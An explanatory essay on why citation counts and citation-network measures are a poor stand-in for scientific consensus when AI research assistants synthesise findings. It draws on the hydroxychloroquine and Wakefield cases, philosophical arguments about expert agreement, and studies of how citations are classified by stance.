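# Citation counts as a stand-in for scientific consensus in automated research synthesis

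## Citations, popularity and scientific consensus

A paper's citation count is the number of later works in a database that list it as a reference. Librarians and funding bodies have long used it as a measure of influence. AI research assistants, which use a language model to search for papers and write a cited answer from them, often use it to choose which findings to base an answer on. An assistant that chooses findings this way can easily present them as the scientific consensus.

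Suppose someone asks such an assistant whether hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, works against COVID-19. The assistant searches, sorts the results by citation count and bases its answer on the top results. Near the top is a March 2020 paper by Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues. In *Global landscape of COVID-19 research*, a survey of 3,727 articles on COVID-19 trials in the Scopus database, that paper ranks sixth, with 3,452 citations, compared with an average of 42.

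Gautret's team gave hydroxychloroquine to 26 patients, some of whom also received the antibiotic azithromycin, and compared them with 16 patients who did not take the drug. By the sixth day, 70 per cent of the treated patients had cleared the virus, against 12.5 per cent of the others. But the team had not assigned patients to the two groups at random, and the review *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019* points out that it left six treated patients out of the analysis, three of whom had gone into intensive care and one of whom had died. Within months, RECOVERY, a far larger British trial, assigned 4,716 hospital patients at random to hydroxychloroquine or usual care. According to *Current COVID-19 treatments*, 27.0 per cent of those on the drug died within 28 days, against 25.0 per cent of those without it. The higher death rate on the drug could be due to chance. The paper reporting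 this result is not among the ten most cited in the Scopus survey, although the tenth has only 1,459 citations.

Greenfield (2024) reported in *RFK Jr. has accused the FDA of suppressing hydroxychloroquine* that Gautret's paper was retracted in December 2024. By July 2026 the paper had 3,224 citations in another database, Web of Science, and ranked second in Retraction Watch's *Top 10 most highly cited retracted papers*.

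AI research assistants answer from papers like this one. In a 2025 test by MIT Technology Review, Elicit drew on five retracted papers, Ai2 ScholarQA on 17 and the search tool Consensus on 18, and none of them mentioned a retraction. After its makers added better retraction data, Consensus cited only five. But such data helps only after a journal has retracted a paper. Gautret's paper kept gathering citations for more than four years before its retraction, and an assistant that checked for a retraction notice during that time would have found none.

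### Papers and claims

The paper was very popular, in the sense that it was widely known and cited, whatever the citing authors thought of its claims. *Mapping Scientific Productivity Trends and Hotspots in Remdesivir Research Publications* makes the same distinction, stating that a citation count quantifies impact and visibility and does not necessarily reflect quality. Even as a measure of popularity, the count depends on the database. Web of Science, for example, counts only citations from journals it indexes.

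Scientific consensus, by contrast, is broad agreement among the relevant experts that a particular claim is true. How broad it must be is disputed. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Boaz Miller reports that the philosopher Aviezer Tucker would allow no dissent within the expert community. Miller finds this too strict. A few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, but nobody would seriously call the field divided on the question, because institutions act on the majority view and the dissenters have no standing in the field.

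Co-citation is the number of later works that cite two given papers together, and researchers use it to group related papers. Research synthesis means combining the findings of many studies to answer one question. For example, *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* pooled 28 randomised trials with 10,319 patients. RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's SOLIDARITY trial dominated the result for hydroxychloroquine because they were by far the largest. Half of the 28 trials were unpublished and had no citation counts, so a synthesis that began from citation counts would have missed them.

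Citation analysis also treats the single document as its unit, as Hjørland (2013) explains in *Citation analysis*, but consensus is about a claim, and one document usually makes several. Gautret's paper made at least three: that hydroxychloroquine lowers the amount of virus in a patient, that azithromycin strengthens the effect, and, in a sentence that *COVID-19 Research* quotes, that doctors should treat patients with both drugs to cure them and slow the spread of the disease. A user who asks whether the treatment works is asking about recovery and survival. Only the recommendation addresses these outcomes, and the paper's data on viral load could not establish that the treatment improves them.

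One of the claims can also hold while another fails. In *A Bayesian reanalysis of the effects of hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin*, researchers computed a Bayes factor for the hydroxychloroquine claim alone, which measures how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than its rival. The factor was about 11 in favour of an effect with the original data, about 4.35 when they put back the patients who had deteriorated, and about 2, which is very weak evidence, when they also dropped the untested patients from the comparison group. A reference list shows none of this, because an entry for the original paper looks the same whichever claim the citing author had in mind, and whether or not that author believed it.

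Conversely, evidence for a single claim, such as that hydroxychloroquine does not prevent deaths, is spread across many papers, none of which has to be famous.

The gap between citation and consensus narrows in one case, which Hjørland takes from a 1978 argument by Henry Small: authors may refer to a paper for much the same purpose for so long that it comes to stand for one method or finding. Small wrote of the "verdict or consensus which emerges (if one does)" from this repeated use. He allowed that there might be no consensus, and he looked for one in the wording around the citations, not in their number.

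### Why the count is attractive

Still, a tool has to choose which papers to use. According to McGill University, the quick mode of the search tool Consensus summarises up to ten papers from their abstracts alone, and its deepest mode goes up to fifty. On a subject with thousands of papers, the answer depends largely on which ones are chosen. Citation counts are easy to look up, exist for nearly every published paper, and require no reading. They also pool the choices of many specialists, unlike the order in which a search engine returns its results.

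Relying on citation counts often gives results that look sensible. Of the ten most cited papers in the Scopus survey, all except Gautret's report randomised trials, including those of the main vaccines and of dexamethasone, a steroid that saved lives in the RECOVERY trial.

A research synthesis tool is in much the same position as an outsider to a field. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He noted that much of what experts say in support of their views is "esoteric", meaning that the novice has no way to check it. The novice can, however, count how many other experts take each side. Counting citations looks like an easy way to do the same on a vast scale, so it shares the strengths and weaknesses of counting experts.

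### When agreement is evidence

Goldman thought that the number of people who hold a view is weaker evidence for it than it seems. If a guru's followers adopt all of the guru's opinions, the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's own word. Likewise, hearing a rumour from a fourth person doesn't make it more credible if all four heard it from the same source.

He then worked the point out in probabilities, using a likelihood ratio, which is the same kind of quantity as the Bayes factor above. Take an expert, X, who believes 80 per cent of the true claims in a field and 20 per cent of the false ones (the figures are only for illustration). X's belief in some claim H is then four times as likely if H is true as if it is false, and a novice who began undecided should now be 80 per cent confident of H. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies by a second ratio:

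P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y reached the view by separate work of the same quality, this ratio is again 4, the product is 16, and confidence rises to about 94 per cent. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and confidence stays at 80 per cent. The ratio is also 1 if Y goes along with X 40 per cent of the time, whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement raises confidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been mistaken.

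Suppose 3,224 researchers cite a paper and endorse its claim. If each judged independently and was 1% more likely to endorse the claim if it is true than if it is false, their combined endorsements favor the claim by a likelihood ratio of more than 80 trillion to one. If each was equally likely to endorse it either way, the ratio is 1, and the endorsements are no evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on an assumption that cannot be checked from the citation count alone.

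Philosophers disagree about how strict the demand for independence should be. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument is true in general. Jennifer Lackey argues that someone who relies on another person's opinion after double-checking it, or after confirming that the person is reliable, does add something. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, largely grants this and proposes a different test based on how predictable the agreement was in advance. If a student copies a neighbour's exam answer without thought, the match was certain beforehand, so the two answers count as one. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, and one person judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody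 ever misapplies either. When the two methods conflict, the millions count for no more than the one, even though none of them copied anyone. Similar reasoning applies to a hundred papers that rest on one dataset.

Wright (2024) argues in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that separate decisions are worth most when experts also bring different skills and knowledge, because ten identical experts who decide separately have, in effect, checked the same evidence ten times. Wright also shows that probability theory alone cannot prove that groups with more independent members are more reliable. Members of a dependent group agree more often, but the mathematics doesn't determine whether the extra agreement is on true claims or false ones. The case for independence therefore depends on a claim about how people reason, namely that a wider range of critics catches more mistakes.

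Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), objects to Goldman on different grounds. Scientists argue with one another and divide up the work, so their views are not independent, and people reasonably trust the result more because of this. Miller suggests that an outsider ask instead whether shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. It probably is when the experts mean the same by their terms and hold to the same standards of evidence, when several different kinds of evidence seem to converge, and when the group is socially diverse. Miller defends the diversity requirement with a thought experiment in which studies of every type agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them.

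Miller's historical example is harder to dismiss. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A prominent scientist named Palmer had published an influential paper in 1954 that seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists generally believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they could from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself to support the bacterial theory. Unrelated pressures had pushed people towards the same wrong answer, and one of them, Palmer's paper, was the kind of paper that a ranking by citations would favour.

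### Three conditions for a citation count

A citation count is a less direct guide to the truth than a vote, because it records references rather than opinions. We can use the arguments above to work out what it would need to measure consensus.

First, a citation has to signal assent, because Goldman's ratios are about what Y believes, and a reference shows that only if authors generally cite claims they accept. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because Miller treats consensus as acceptance, which means taking a claim for granted in one's reasoning, with or without private conviction. An author who builds on an earlier result does that. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, Shwed and Bearman (2010) tried to read consensus from citation networks. As Miller's review of the debate notes, they needed to assume only that a citation is more likely to show agreement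 than disagreement. Bruggeman and colleagues challenged even this assumption, replying that different groupings appear once one separates positive citations from negative ones.

Citing authors must also judge independently. Complete isolation is neither possible nor desirable, for the reasons that Lackey and Miller give, but enough of these authors must be people who would have objected, or cited something else, if the claim had been false. Otherwise the count may still reflect a kind of agreement, like that among the guru's followers, but it gives a reader no further reason to believe the claim.

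Finally, the count has to differ between settled and contested claims. By the same likelihood ratio, a high count is evidence that experts agree only to the extent that high counts are more common when experts agree than when they are divided. One reason to doubt this is that a count includes the authors who cited a paper but leaves out everyone who sided with its rival, whereas Goldman insists that a novice weigh both camps, considering how reliable and how independent the members of each are. For example, two trials of the antiviral drug remdesivir are among the ten most cited papers in the Scopus survey, with 4,160 and 2,234 citations. The first found that patients recovered faster on the drug and the second found no statistically significant benefit, but a reader could not tell from either count that the other trial existed.

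Co-citation must meet the same three conditions, and it adds an uncertainty, because two papers that are often cited together may support each other or disagree. Whether real counts meet the conditions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by field and by a paper's age. Research needs to establish how often, and where, a high citation count or a strong co-citation link comes from people who accepted a claim on their own judgement, and how often it shows only that a paper is well known.

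## What a citation says about the work it cites

Citation counts can stand in for consensus only if a citation signals agreement, but authors also cite papers to credit earlier work, name the source of a method, give background, persuade readers that a respected paper supports their view, or dispute a finding.

Citing a method comes close to endorsing it. Garfield, Malin and Small, in *Citation Data as Science Indicators*, noted that papers like the one by Lowry and colleagues on measuring protein were consistently the most cited in the Science Citation Index, the database that Garfield's institute compiled. A biochemist who uses Lowry's procedure relies on it for her experiment. But she is accepting that the procedure works, and people rarely ask an AI research assistant whether a procedure works.

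In machine learning, authors often cite a rival system because they want to beat it. *Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) covers 127 papers on teaching computers to label the objects in three-dimensional scans. The paper the others cited most describes a standard baseline, a system against which researchers measure newer ones. Such citations show that researchers take the system seriously, and often that they think they have improved on it.

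Most of a paper's citations can come from works that dispute it. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a fraudulent paper linking vaccination to autism, which the journal later retracted. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* sorts 1,153 works that cite the paper by how they treat it. It classes 838 (72.7 per cent) as negative, 106 as perfunctory and only 94 as affirmative. Of the affirmative works, 15 had Wakefield as an author, and 49 came out by 2003, before the paper's partial retraction.

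Most discredited papers do not attract as much attention as Wakefield's. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, read 238 documents that cited already retracted articles between January 2015 and March 2016. The vast majority of the citations were positive, even where the journal had retracted the article for fabricated data. Wakefield's fraud was so famous that authors knew to treat his paper with contempt, but those who cited less notorious papers may not have known they were discredited.

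### Papers that stand for an idea

Some evidence supports Henry Small's idea that a much-cited paper becomes the symbol of a concept. Garfield, Malin and Small describe a study of highly cited chemistry papers in which researchers sampled the articles citing each paper and noted the words used to refer to it. The more citations a paper had, the more uniform the wording was. Certain papers always came with the phrase "Hammond's postulate" or "orbital symmetry rules", for example. A reference to such a paper works much like a technical term, and authors add it to make clear which idea they mean.

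Specialists who cite a paper in uniform wording agree on what it is about, but they may still think it is wrong. Garfield and colleagues warned that "important should not be confused with correct", and gave the example of polywater, a supposed new form of water that caused great excitement in the 1960s and turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Some polywater papers drew many citations that disputed or criticised them, because the substance would have mattered so much if it had existed.

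Acceptance can also lower a count. Garfield and colleagues pointed out that an idea may become so familiar that authors stop citing its source, or a newer paper may restate it more usefully and be cited instead. The first of Niels Bohr's 1913 papers on the structure of the atom received six citations in the 1973 index. Physicists had moved on to other problems, and Garfield and colleagues did not conclude from the low count that the paper lacked lasting value.

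### How often authors dispute what they cite

Open dispute is rare across science as a whole. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021) searched 145 million citing sentences from nearly 4.8 million English-language articles in Elsevier journals and classed 0.31 per cent of the sentences as disagreement.

Their method relied on thirteen signal terms, including "no consensus" and words beginning with "controvers", "contradict" or "refut". They searched for each term alone and then within four words of a filter word, such as "studies", "theory", "method" or "results", which made 65 searches. From the results of nearly every search they drew 50 sentences at random, and two members of the team independently judged whether each sentence expressed disagreement. They kept only the 23 searches for which both judges accepted at least 80 per cent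 of the sentences.

The threshold excluded genuine disagreement along with the noise. Words beginning with "differ" appeared in two million sentences, more than any other signal term, but no search that used them passed. Searches for words beginning with "contrast" passed only when paired with a word like "theory" or "hypothesis". The method also misses disagreement that is clear only from the neighbouring sentences, that authors express in technical language, or that they voice at conferences and never write down.

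A broader search with the same terms could have found several times as much disagreement, but still in only a small share of sentences. If Lamers and colleagues had lowered the threshold to 70 per cent, the number of disagreeing sentences would have risen from 455,625 to 574,020, or 0.39 per cent of the total. Only about 3 per cent of sentences contained any of the thirteen terms, and that includes false hits.

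Lamers and colleagues cite two other estimates in the same range. Catalini, Lacetera and Oettl classified more than 750,000 references in the *Journal of Immunology* and found about 2 per cent of them negative. The other estimate is 0.8 per cent for "disputing" citations. These figures are not quite comparable with the 0.31 per cent found by Lamers and colleagues, who also counted sentences reporting that a question is controversial, even if the authors took no side. Some of their 0.31 per cent are therefore not negative citations of any particular paper.

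The rate differed about tenfold between fields:

| Field | Citing sentences that express disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

Fields may differ in how often citing sentences express disagreement because mathematicians agree more than sociologists do, or because scholars in many humanities fields customarily frame an argument as an attack on their predecessors. Some of the difference also comes from the search terms, because political scientists write about debates and conflicts that don't involve their colleagues. Lamers and colleagues could not separate the effects of subject matter from those of a field's culture. A disagreement rate of 0.5 per cent of citing sentences would be slightly below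 average in the social sciences and about eight times the average in mathematics, so an assistant would have to judge a paper's rate against its own field.

On these figures, Shwed and Bearman's assumption about what a citation is more likely to show looks safe for most papers. But researchers who think a paper is wrong can choose not to cite it, and those who publish their disagreement hardly affect its count. Lamers and colleagues compared 109,545 papers, in the year another author first cited them in a context of disagreement, with papers that had received the same number of citations that year. The following year, the papers cited in disagreement averaged 3.03 citations, against an expected 3.08. Two years later the gap was even smaller.

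Disagreement is easier to find in review articles, which survey the research on a subject. About a quarter of them contained at least one disagreeing sentence, compared with 3.5 per cent of all publications.

### When the cited paper does not support the statement

Even an author who means to endorse a paper may credit it with something it does not contain. Since the 1980s, researchers in medicine have measured how often this happens by comparing statements in journal articles with the sources cited for them. The newest pooled estimate, from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), is that 16.9 per cent of such statements are incorrect (95 per cent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). It combines 46 studies covering about 32,000 statements.

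About half of these errors, or 8.0 per cent of all statements, were major, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. One early study found a claim that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, keep their immediate memory span, but the sources cited for it did not mention the syndrome. Minor errors are slips such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

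Older estimates of the quotation error rate differ mainly because of how researchers counted. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported 25.4 per cent, while *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* reported 14.5 per cent. An article often cites the same reference more than once, so dividing the number of errors by the number of references overstates the rate. When Baethge and Jergas reanalysed the studies from their 2015 paper to allow for this, the figure fell to 17.0 per cent. The error rate has not improved in four decades. It varies widely between studies, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 per cent. All this evidence comes from medicine, so the rate in other fields could be quite different.

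*Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals* classifies only 63 per cent of 334 citations of review articles as correct. In 15 per cent of cases, the citing authors had misinterpreted the review. One article credited a review with specific figures on how temperature affects plankton, which the review does not contain. The other 22 per cent were "lazy" citations, which credited the review with a finding from someone else's study. A lazy citation may still show assent to the finding, but it raises the citation count of a paper that did not produce the evidence.

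If the medical average holds, about 8% of citing statements attribute to the cited paper a claim it does not support. A person or program has to check the cited paper to find these errors, because a confident misquotation looks just like an accurate one.

### Labelling stance by machine

Software can at least pick out citations whose wording reveals a judgement, by labelling each citing passage as supporting, disputing or merely mentioning the work it cites. The commercial tool scite does this with a model that Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021) trained on examples labelled by people. By the time of their paper, they had built a database of more than 880 million citing statements, each marked as supporting, contrasting or mentioning.

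Scite classifies 92.6 per cent of citation statements as mentioning the cited work, 6.5 per cent as supporting it and 0.8 per cent as contrasting with it, according to its makers' figures, quoted in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2023). Its index meant to show the level of scholarly consensus around a paper divides the supporting statements by the sum of the supporting and contrasting ones. For the whole database this gives about 0.89, which sounds like strong agreement but leaves out the mentioning statements, more than nine-tenths of the total.

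Bakker and colleagues checked scite's labels by hand, using 324 references to retracted papers in systematic reviews (studies that gather all the research on a question). Scite had classified only 98 of the references, mostly because it lacked the citation or the full text of the review. It had labelled 96 of these as mentioning, two as supporting and none as contrasting, while Bakker and colleagues judged 42 to be supporting, 39 mentioning and 17 contrasting.

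Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025), four employees and shareholders of the company that owns scite, objected to this test in *Reply to Bakker et al*. They point out that scite calls a citation supporting or contrasting only if the citing authors present evidence for or against the claim. Bakker and colleagues had instead counted a citation as supporting if the review included the retracted study in its results without noting the retraction or seriously criticising the research. The objection is fair, and it means the test does not measure how well scite performs its own task. But including a study in a review's results is a form of acceptance that matters a great deal to readers, and scite labels such a citation as mentioning. Its labels therefore miss much of the acceptance that a citation count is supposed to capture.

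Whether a citation counts as negative depends on the definition. Rife and colleagues give the example of a sentence calling Wakefield's paper "now-discredited", which scite labels as mentioning because it offers no new evidence. It would be negative under the definition in *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses*, a study of research on masks, because the citing author is asking readers to disregard Wakefield's paper. In another example, the citing authors report no difference in brain activity between two groups, in contrast to several earlier studies. Scite labels this as contrasting, but under the mask study's definition a conflicting result is negative only if the authors also criticise the earlier work. The searches that Lamers and colleagues kept would have missed both sentences.

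Newer systems use general-purpose language models for the labelling. Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran gave a model every paragraph in which one of their 127 papers discussed another paper. They asked it to state the claim being made and label it as critique, adoption, benchmark or neutral, with more than one label allowed. In the resulting network of 8,260 claims, the model labelled 4,206 as neutral, 2,489 as benchmark, 1,474 as adoption and 723 as critique.

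To test the model's labels, one of the researchers labelled 150 passages by hand. Agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 depending on the label. It was only about 0.49 on SciCite, a public collection of sentences that other researchers had labelled. The hand-labelled test shows that the model can follow Ding and colleagues' definitions on the kind of text they designed it for, as judged by one person working from the same instructions. The SciCite result is probably a better guide to how such a system would do in an unfamiliar field, although SciCite labels single sentences and the model normally works with whole paragraphs.

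People also find it hard to classify citations. *A Large-Scale Dataset and Citation Intent Classification in Turkish with LLMs* (2025) reports that human annotators varied in how they distinguished supporting citations from differing ones, and that language models sometimes gave the same sentence different labels on different runs. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports more encouraging results. When two language models labelled the same citations, one called a citation supporting and the other called it contrasting in only 2 to 9 per cent of cases. Nearly all their disagreements were about whether a citation was a mere mention. But two models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

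The same researchers found that citations written by language models are less likely to be contrasting than those written by people. As more scientists draft papers with such models, negative citations could become rarer even if scientists' views of the cited work stay the same.

### Why most flags can be false

Because negative citations are so rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 per cent of citations are negative, and that a classifier catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 citations, 100 are negative and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. The share of its flags that are right is therefore

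90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

or about 15 per cent.

These error rates are realistic. Ding and colleagues' figures imply that their model found 41 of the 42 critiques in the hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged five of the other 108 passages, or 4.6 per cent. Because critiques made up more than a quarter of the sample, 41 of the model's 46 flags were right. If only 1 per cent of citations were negative, about 18 per cent of flags would be right at the same error rates. Five false alarms are too few for a precise estimate, but the flags would be much less reliable than in the test.

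The classifier's flags are more reliable when a paper really is controversial. If 72.7 per cent of the citations to a paper are negative, as for Wakefield's paper, the classifier in the example would flag about 67 per cent of all citations to it, and 98 per cent of those flags would be right. It would still flag about 5 per cent of the citations to a paper that nobody disputed. A flag rate of 6 per cent is therefore almost no evidence of dispute, whereas 30 per cent would be strong evidence.

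A stricter classifier would raise fewer false alarms but miss more disputes, a trade-off Lamers and colleagues accepted with their 80 per cent threshold. Whether this is better depends on how the flags are used. Someone who reads all 585 flagged passages in the example will find 90 of the 100 disputes without reading the other 9,415 citations. A tool that only counts the flags will report nearly six times as many disputes as there are.

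## Co-citation and citation networks as measures of agreement

Labelling citing passages one at a time is slow for people and error-prone for software. Some researchers have looked for agreement in the pattern of citations rather than in the wording around them. They reason that authors who share a view tend to cite the same papers, while rival camps cite different ones. If so, a program could detect a consensus from reference lists alone.

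### Papers that authors cite together

The simplest such pattern is co-citation, which Small (1973) introduced as a measure in *Co‐citation in the scientific literature*. He calculated it by counting the documents in the Science Citation Index that cited both papers in a pair. He drew a co-citation network for particle physics and proposed that clusters of co-cited papers could help to map scientific specialities and improve indexing.

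Suppose that paper P concludes that a drug works, paper Q concludes that it does not, and paper R describes a laboratory method. Five later papers cite them as follows, with 1 for a citation and 0 for none:

| Citing paper | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To get the co-citation count of P and Q, multiply their columns row by row and add the results. A row contributes 1 only if that paper cites both, so the answer is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 3. Doing this for every pair of columns amounts to a matrix product. If A is the table above and Aᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, the co-citation table is

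C = AᵀA

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal holds each paper's own citation count, and the other cells hold the co-citations.

Raw co-citations favour famous papers, because a paper that everyone cites will appear alongside almost anything in its field. A common correction is Salton's cosine, named after the computer scientist Gerard Salton:

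cosine of P and Q = C(P, Q) ÷ √(C(P, P) × C(Q, Q))

The score runs from 0, when no paper cites both, to 1, when every paper that cites one also cites the other. P and Q score 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75. P and R score about 0.71, and Q and R about 0.35.

The two papers that contradict each other have the strongest link, on both the raw count and the cosine. That is expected, since anyone writing about whether the drug works has to deal with both. The score indicates that P and Q are about the same topic, but it would be just as high if Q had confirmed P. The two remdesivir trials in the Scopus survey, which reached different conclusions about the drug, are probably such a pair.

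Some researchers nevertheless treat shared references as a sign of agreement. *Bibliographic coupling*, the reverse of co-citation, links two papers by the references they share. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* calls such sharing "perhaps the most direct expression of scholarly consensus". To make the authors' choices independent, the study sensibly compared papers published at almost the same time, in January 2012, whose authors could hardly have taken references from one another. But papers 1 and 2 in the example have identical reference lists, and one could side with P and the other with Q. Shared references show that authors agree on which papers matter to a question, but authors who disagree about the answer need that agreement too.

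### Measuring how divided a literature is

Shwed and Bearman studied whole literatures instead of pairs of papers, using the direct citations between papers in each literature. They argue in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* that internal divisions matter less to the structure of the network as a consensus forms. They measured these divisions by modularity, a score for how cleanly a network splits into groups.

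Modularity compares the share of links that fall inside the groups with the share that would fall there if the papers kept the same number of links but made them at random. To calculate it, take for each group

(links inside the group ÷ all links) − (link ends in the group ÷ all link ends)²

and add up the results. For example, take eight papers in two groups of four, with 12 citation links among them. If five links lie inside each group and two run between the groups, each group has half of the 24 link ends, so the modularity is 2 × (5/12 − 1/4), or about 0.33. With six links inside each group and none between, it would be 0.5. With three inside each group and six between, it would be 0, and the division would be no better than chance. In practice, software searches for a division with a high score.

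The procedure begins with a keyword search, as adams and Light (2015) explain in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*. For sunlight and cancer, Shwed and Bearman collected papers containing one term such as "solar" or "tanning" and another such as "melanoma". The researcher then builds citation networks for a series of overlapping periods, whose length depends on the typical age of the references, and calculates each network's modularity. Because modularity varies with network size, the researcher scales each score by the logarithm of the number of papers. If the resulting curve falls and stays low, Shwed and Bearman infer that scientists have reached a consensus.

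They tried this on questions that scientists now regard as settled, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does, and on others that were still in dispute in 2010, such as whether mobile phones cause cancer. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, later described the courses that such debates take:

- In a spiral, as in research on climate change, recent answers quickly lead to new questions in new areas.
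- In a cycle, as in smoking research in the 1950s, the field stagnates around old questions.
- In a flat pattern, as in research on autism and vaccines, scientists keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside.

The timing of official statements gives the method some support. According to adams and Light, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 report on climate change and the International Agency for Research on Cancer's 1997 report on ultraviolet radiation both came soon after modularity had fallen sharply. The timing fits less well for smoking, where the US Surgeon General's first report came out before modularity had settled. These are only a few cases, and in several of them Shwed and Bearman already knew how the question had turned out.

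The modularity curve also does not show which position scientists settled on. They came to agree that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not, and both agreements should produce low modularity. Someone has to read at least some of the papers to learn what the consensus is.

A score can also fall for other reasons. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reports that modularity in research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited, fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. It concludes that the development of such measures had somewhat consolidated, and cites as support a handbook and an influential textbook published at about the same time. But modularity could also have fallen because critics and defenders of the impact factor began citing each other more in order to argue.

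### Rival camps or separate specialities

Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman's groups are specialised subfields, not opposing camps. They also argued that a small proportion of negative citations is enough to change the groups considerably. Traag's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms and Dynamical Models for Communities and Reputation in Social Networks*, gives a fuller account of their tests.

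Traag accepts that most citations in ordinary science signal agreement. The dispute is about whether it is safe to ignore the few that don't, and whether rival camps avoid citing each other.

To test the effect of negative citations, Traag and colleagues made a random 5 or 10 per cent of the citations negative in the literatures on smoking and on sunlight, then divided each network into groups again. Their approach builds on *Community detection in networks with positive and negative links* (Traag and Bruggeman, 2008), which extended an existing method to handle both kinds of link and used it to sort countries into power blocs by their alliances and disputes. The method looks for groups with many positive links and few negative ones inside them. After 100 repetitions for each year, the papers fell into noticeably different groups, even when only 5 per cent of the citations were changed. The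 differences were larger than those between repeated runs on the unaltered data, which vary a little because the algorithm is approximate.

Five per cent is well above most estimates of how often scientists openly dispute what they cite, so the test probably exaggerates the number of negative links. Traag replies that real negative links would distort the results more than random ones, because they tend to run between particular groups. The bigger problem is that the test tracks which group each paper belongs to, while Shwed and Bearman relied on the modularity of the whole network, which can stay nearly the same when papers change groups. The test therefore undermines any claim about who is on which side, but it does not show that the curves are wrong.

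The evidence on specialities is stronger. Traag and colleagues also searched the abstracts of most of the smoking papers for words that were frequent in one group and rare in the others. The top words for one group included "breast" and "women", and for another "cervic" and "hpv", the virus that causes cervical cancer. Other groups had formed around pancreatic cancer, a tumour-suppressing gene called p53, or two cancer-causing chemicals in tobacco smoke. Researchers on breast cancer and researchers on p53 may seldom cite each other because they work on different things. The words gave no sign that the groups disagreed about whether smoking causes cancer.

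Disagreement can also be hidden inside a group, as with P and Q. Traag illustrates this with a debate about the integration of minorities in the Netherlands. A colleague had read 149 long newspaper articles on the subject from 2002 to 2004 and coded 1,779 references to other people and institutions as positive (318), neutral (930) or negative (531). With the neutral references removed and all the rest treated as positive, the network split into several dense groups. It split into two large camps when the negative references were treated as negative. Most members of one camp argued against stigmatising Islam and minorities, while most members of the other saw mass migration and radical Islam as a threat. The camps referred to each other often, mostly to disagree, so a lack of references between groups did not indicate hostility.

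Negative references outnumbered positive ones in that debate, which is very unlike science. The example shows that ignoring whether references are positive or negative can hide a real division, but not how often this happens in research. Traag concludes that specialisation explains the groups in scientific networks better than disagreement does, and that little can be said about consensus until someone identifies the negative citations.

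Modularity can also change for reasons that have little to do with researchers' opinions. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracks it in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, linking articles by their shared references. Modularity rose overall while the field advanced rapidly, which seems more likely to reflect specialisation than growing dispute. But it dropped sharply in both journals in the late 1990s, after they began to put discipline-like labels on their articles, and HIV researchers are unlikely to have suddenly resolved their differences at that point.

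### Can the method do without expert judgement?

In their 2012 reply, Shwed and Bearman say their critics misunderstood the role of groups in the procedure. They also call the proposed remedy self-defeating, because deciding whether a citation is negative takes expert evaluation, which they had designed the method to avoid. According to the summary of their research grant on Grantome, a database of research funding, this mattered because opponents of a scientific claim can dismiss the experts who promote it as pursuing a political agenda. A measure based only on the structure of the literature would prevent this and let members of the public judge the state of a science for themselves.

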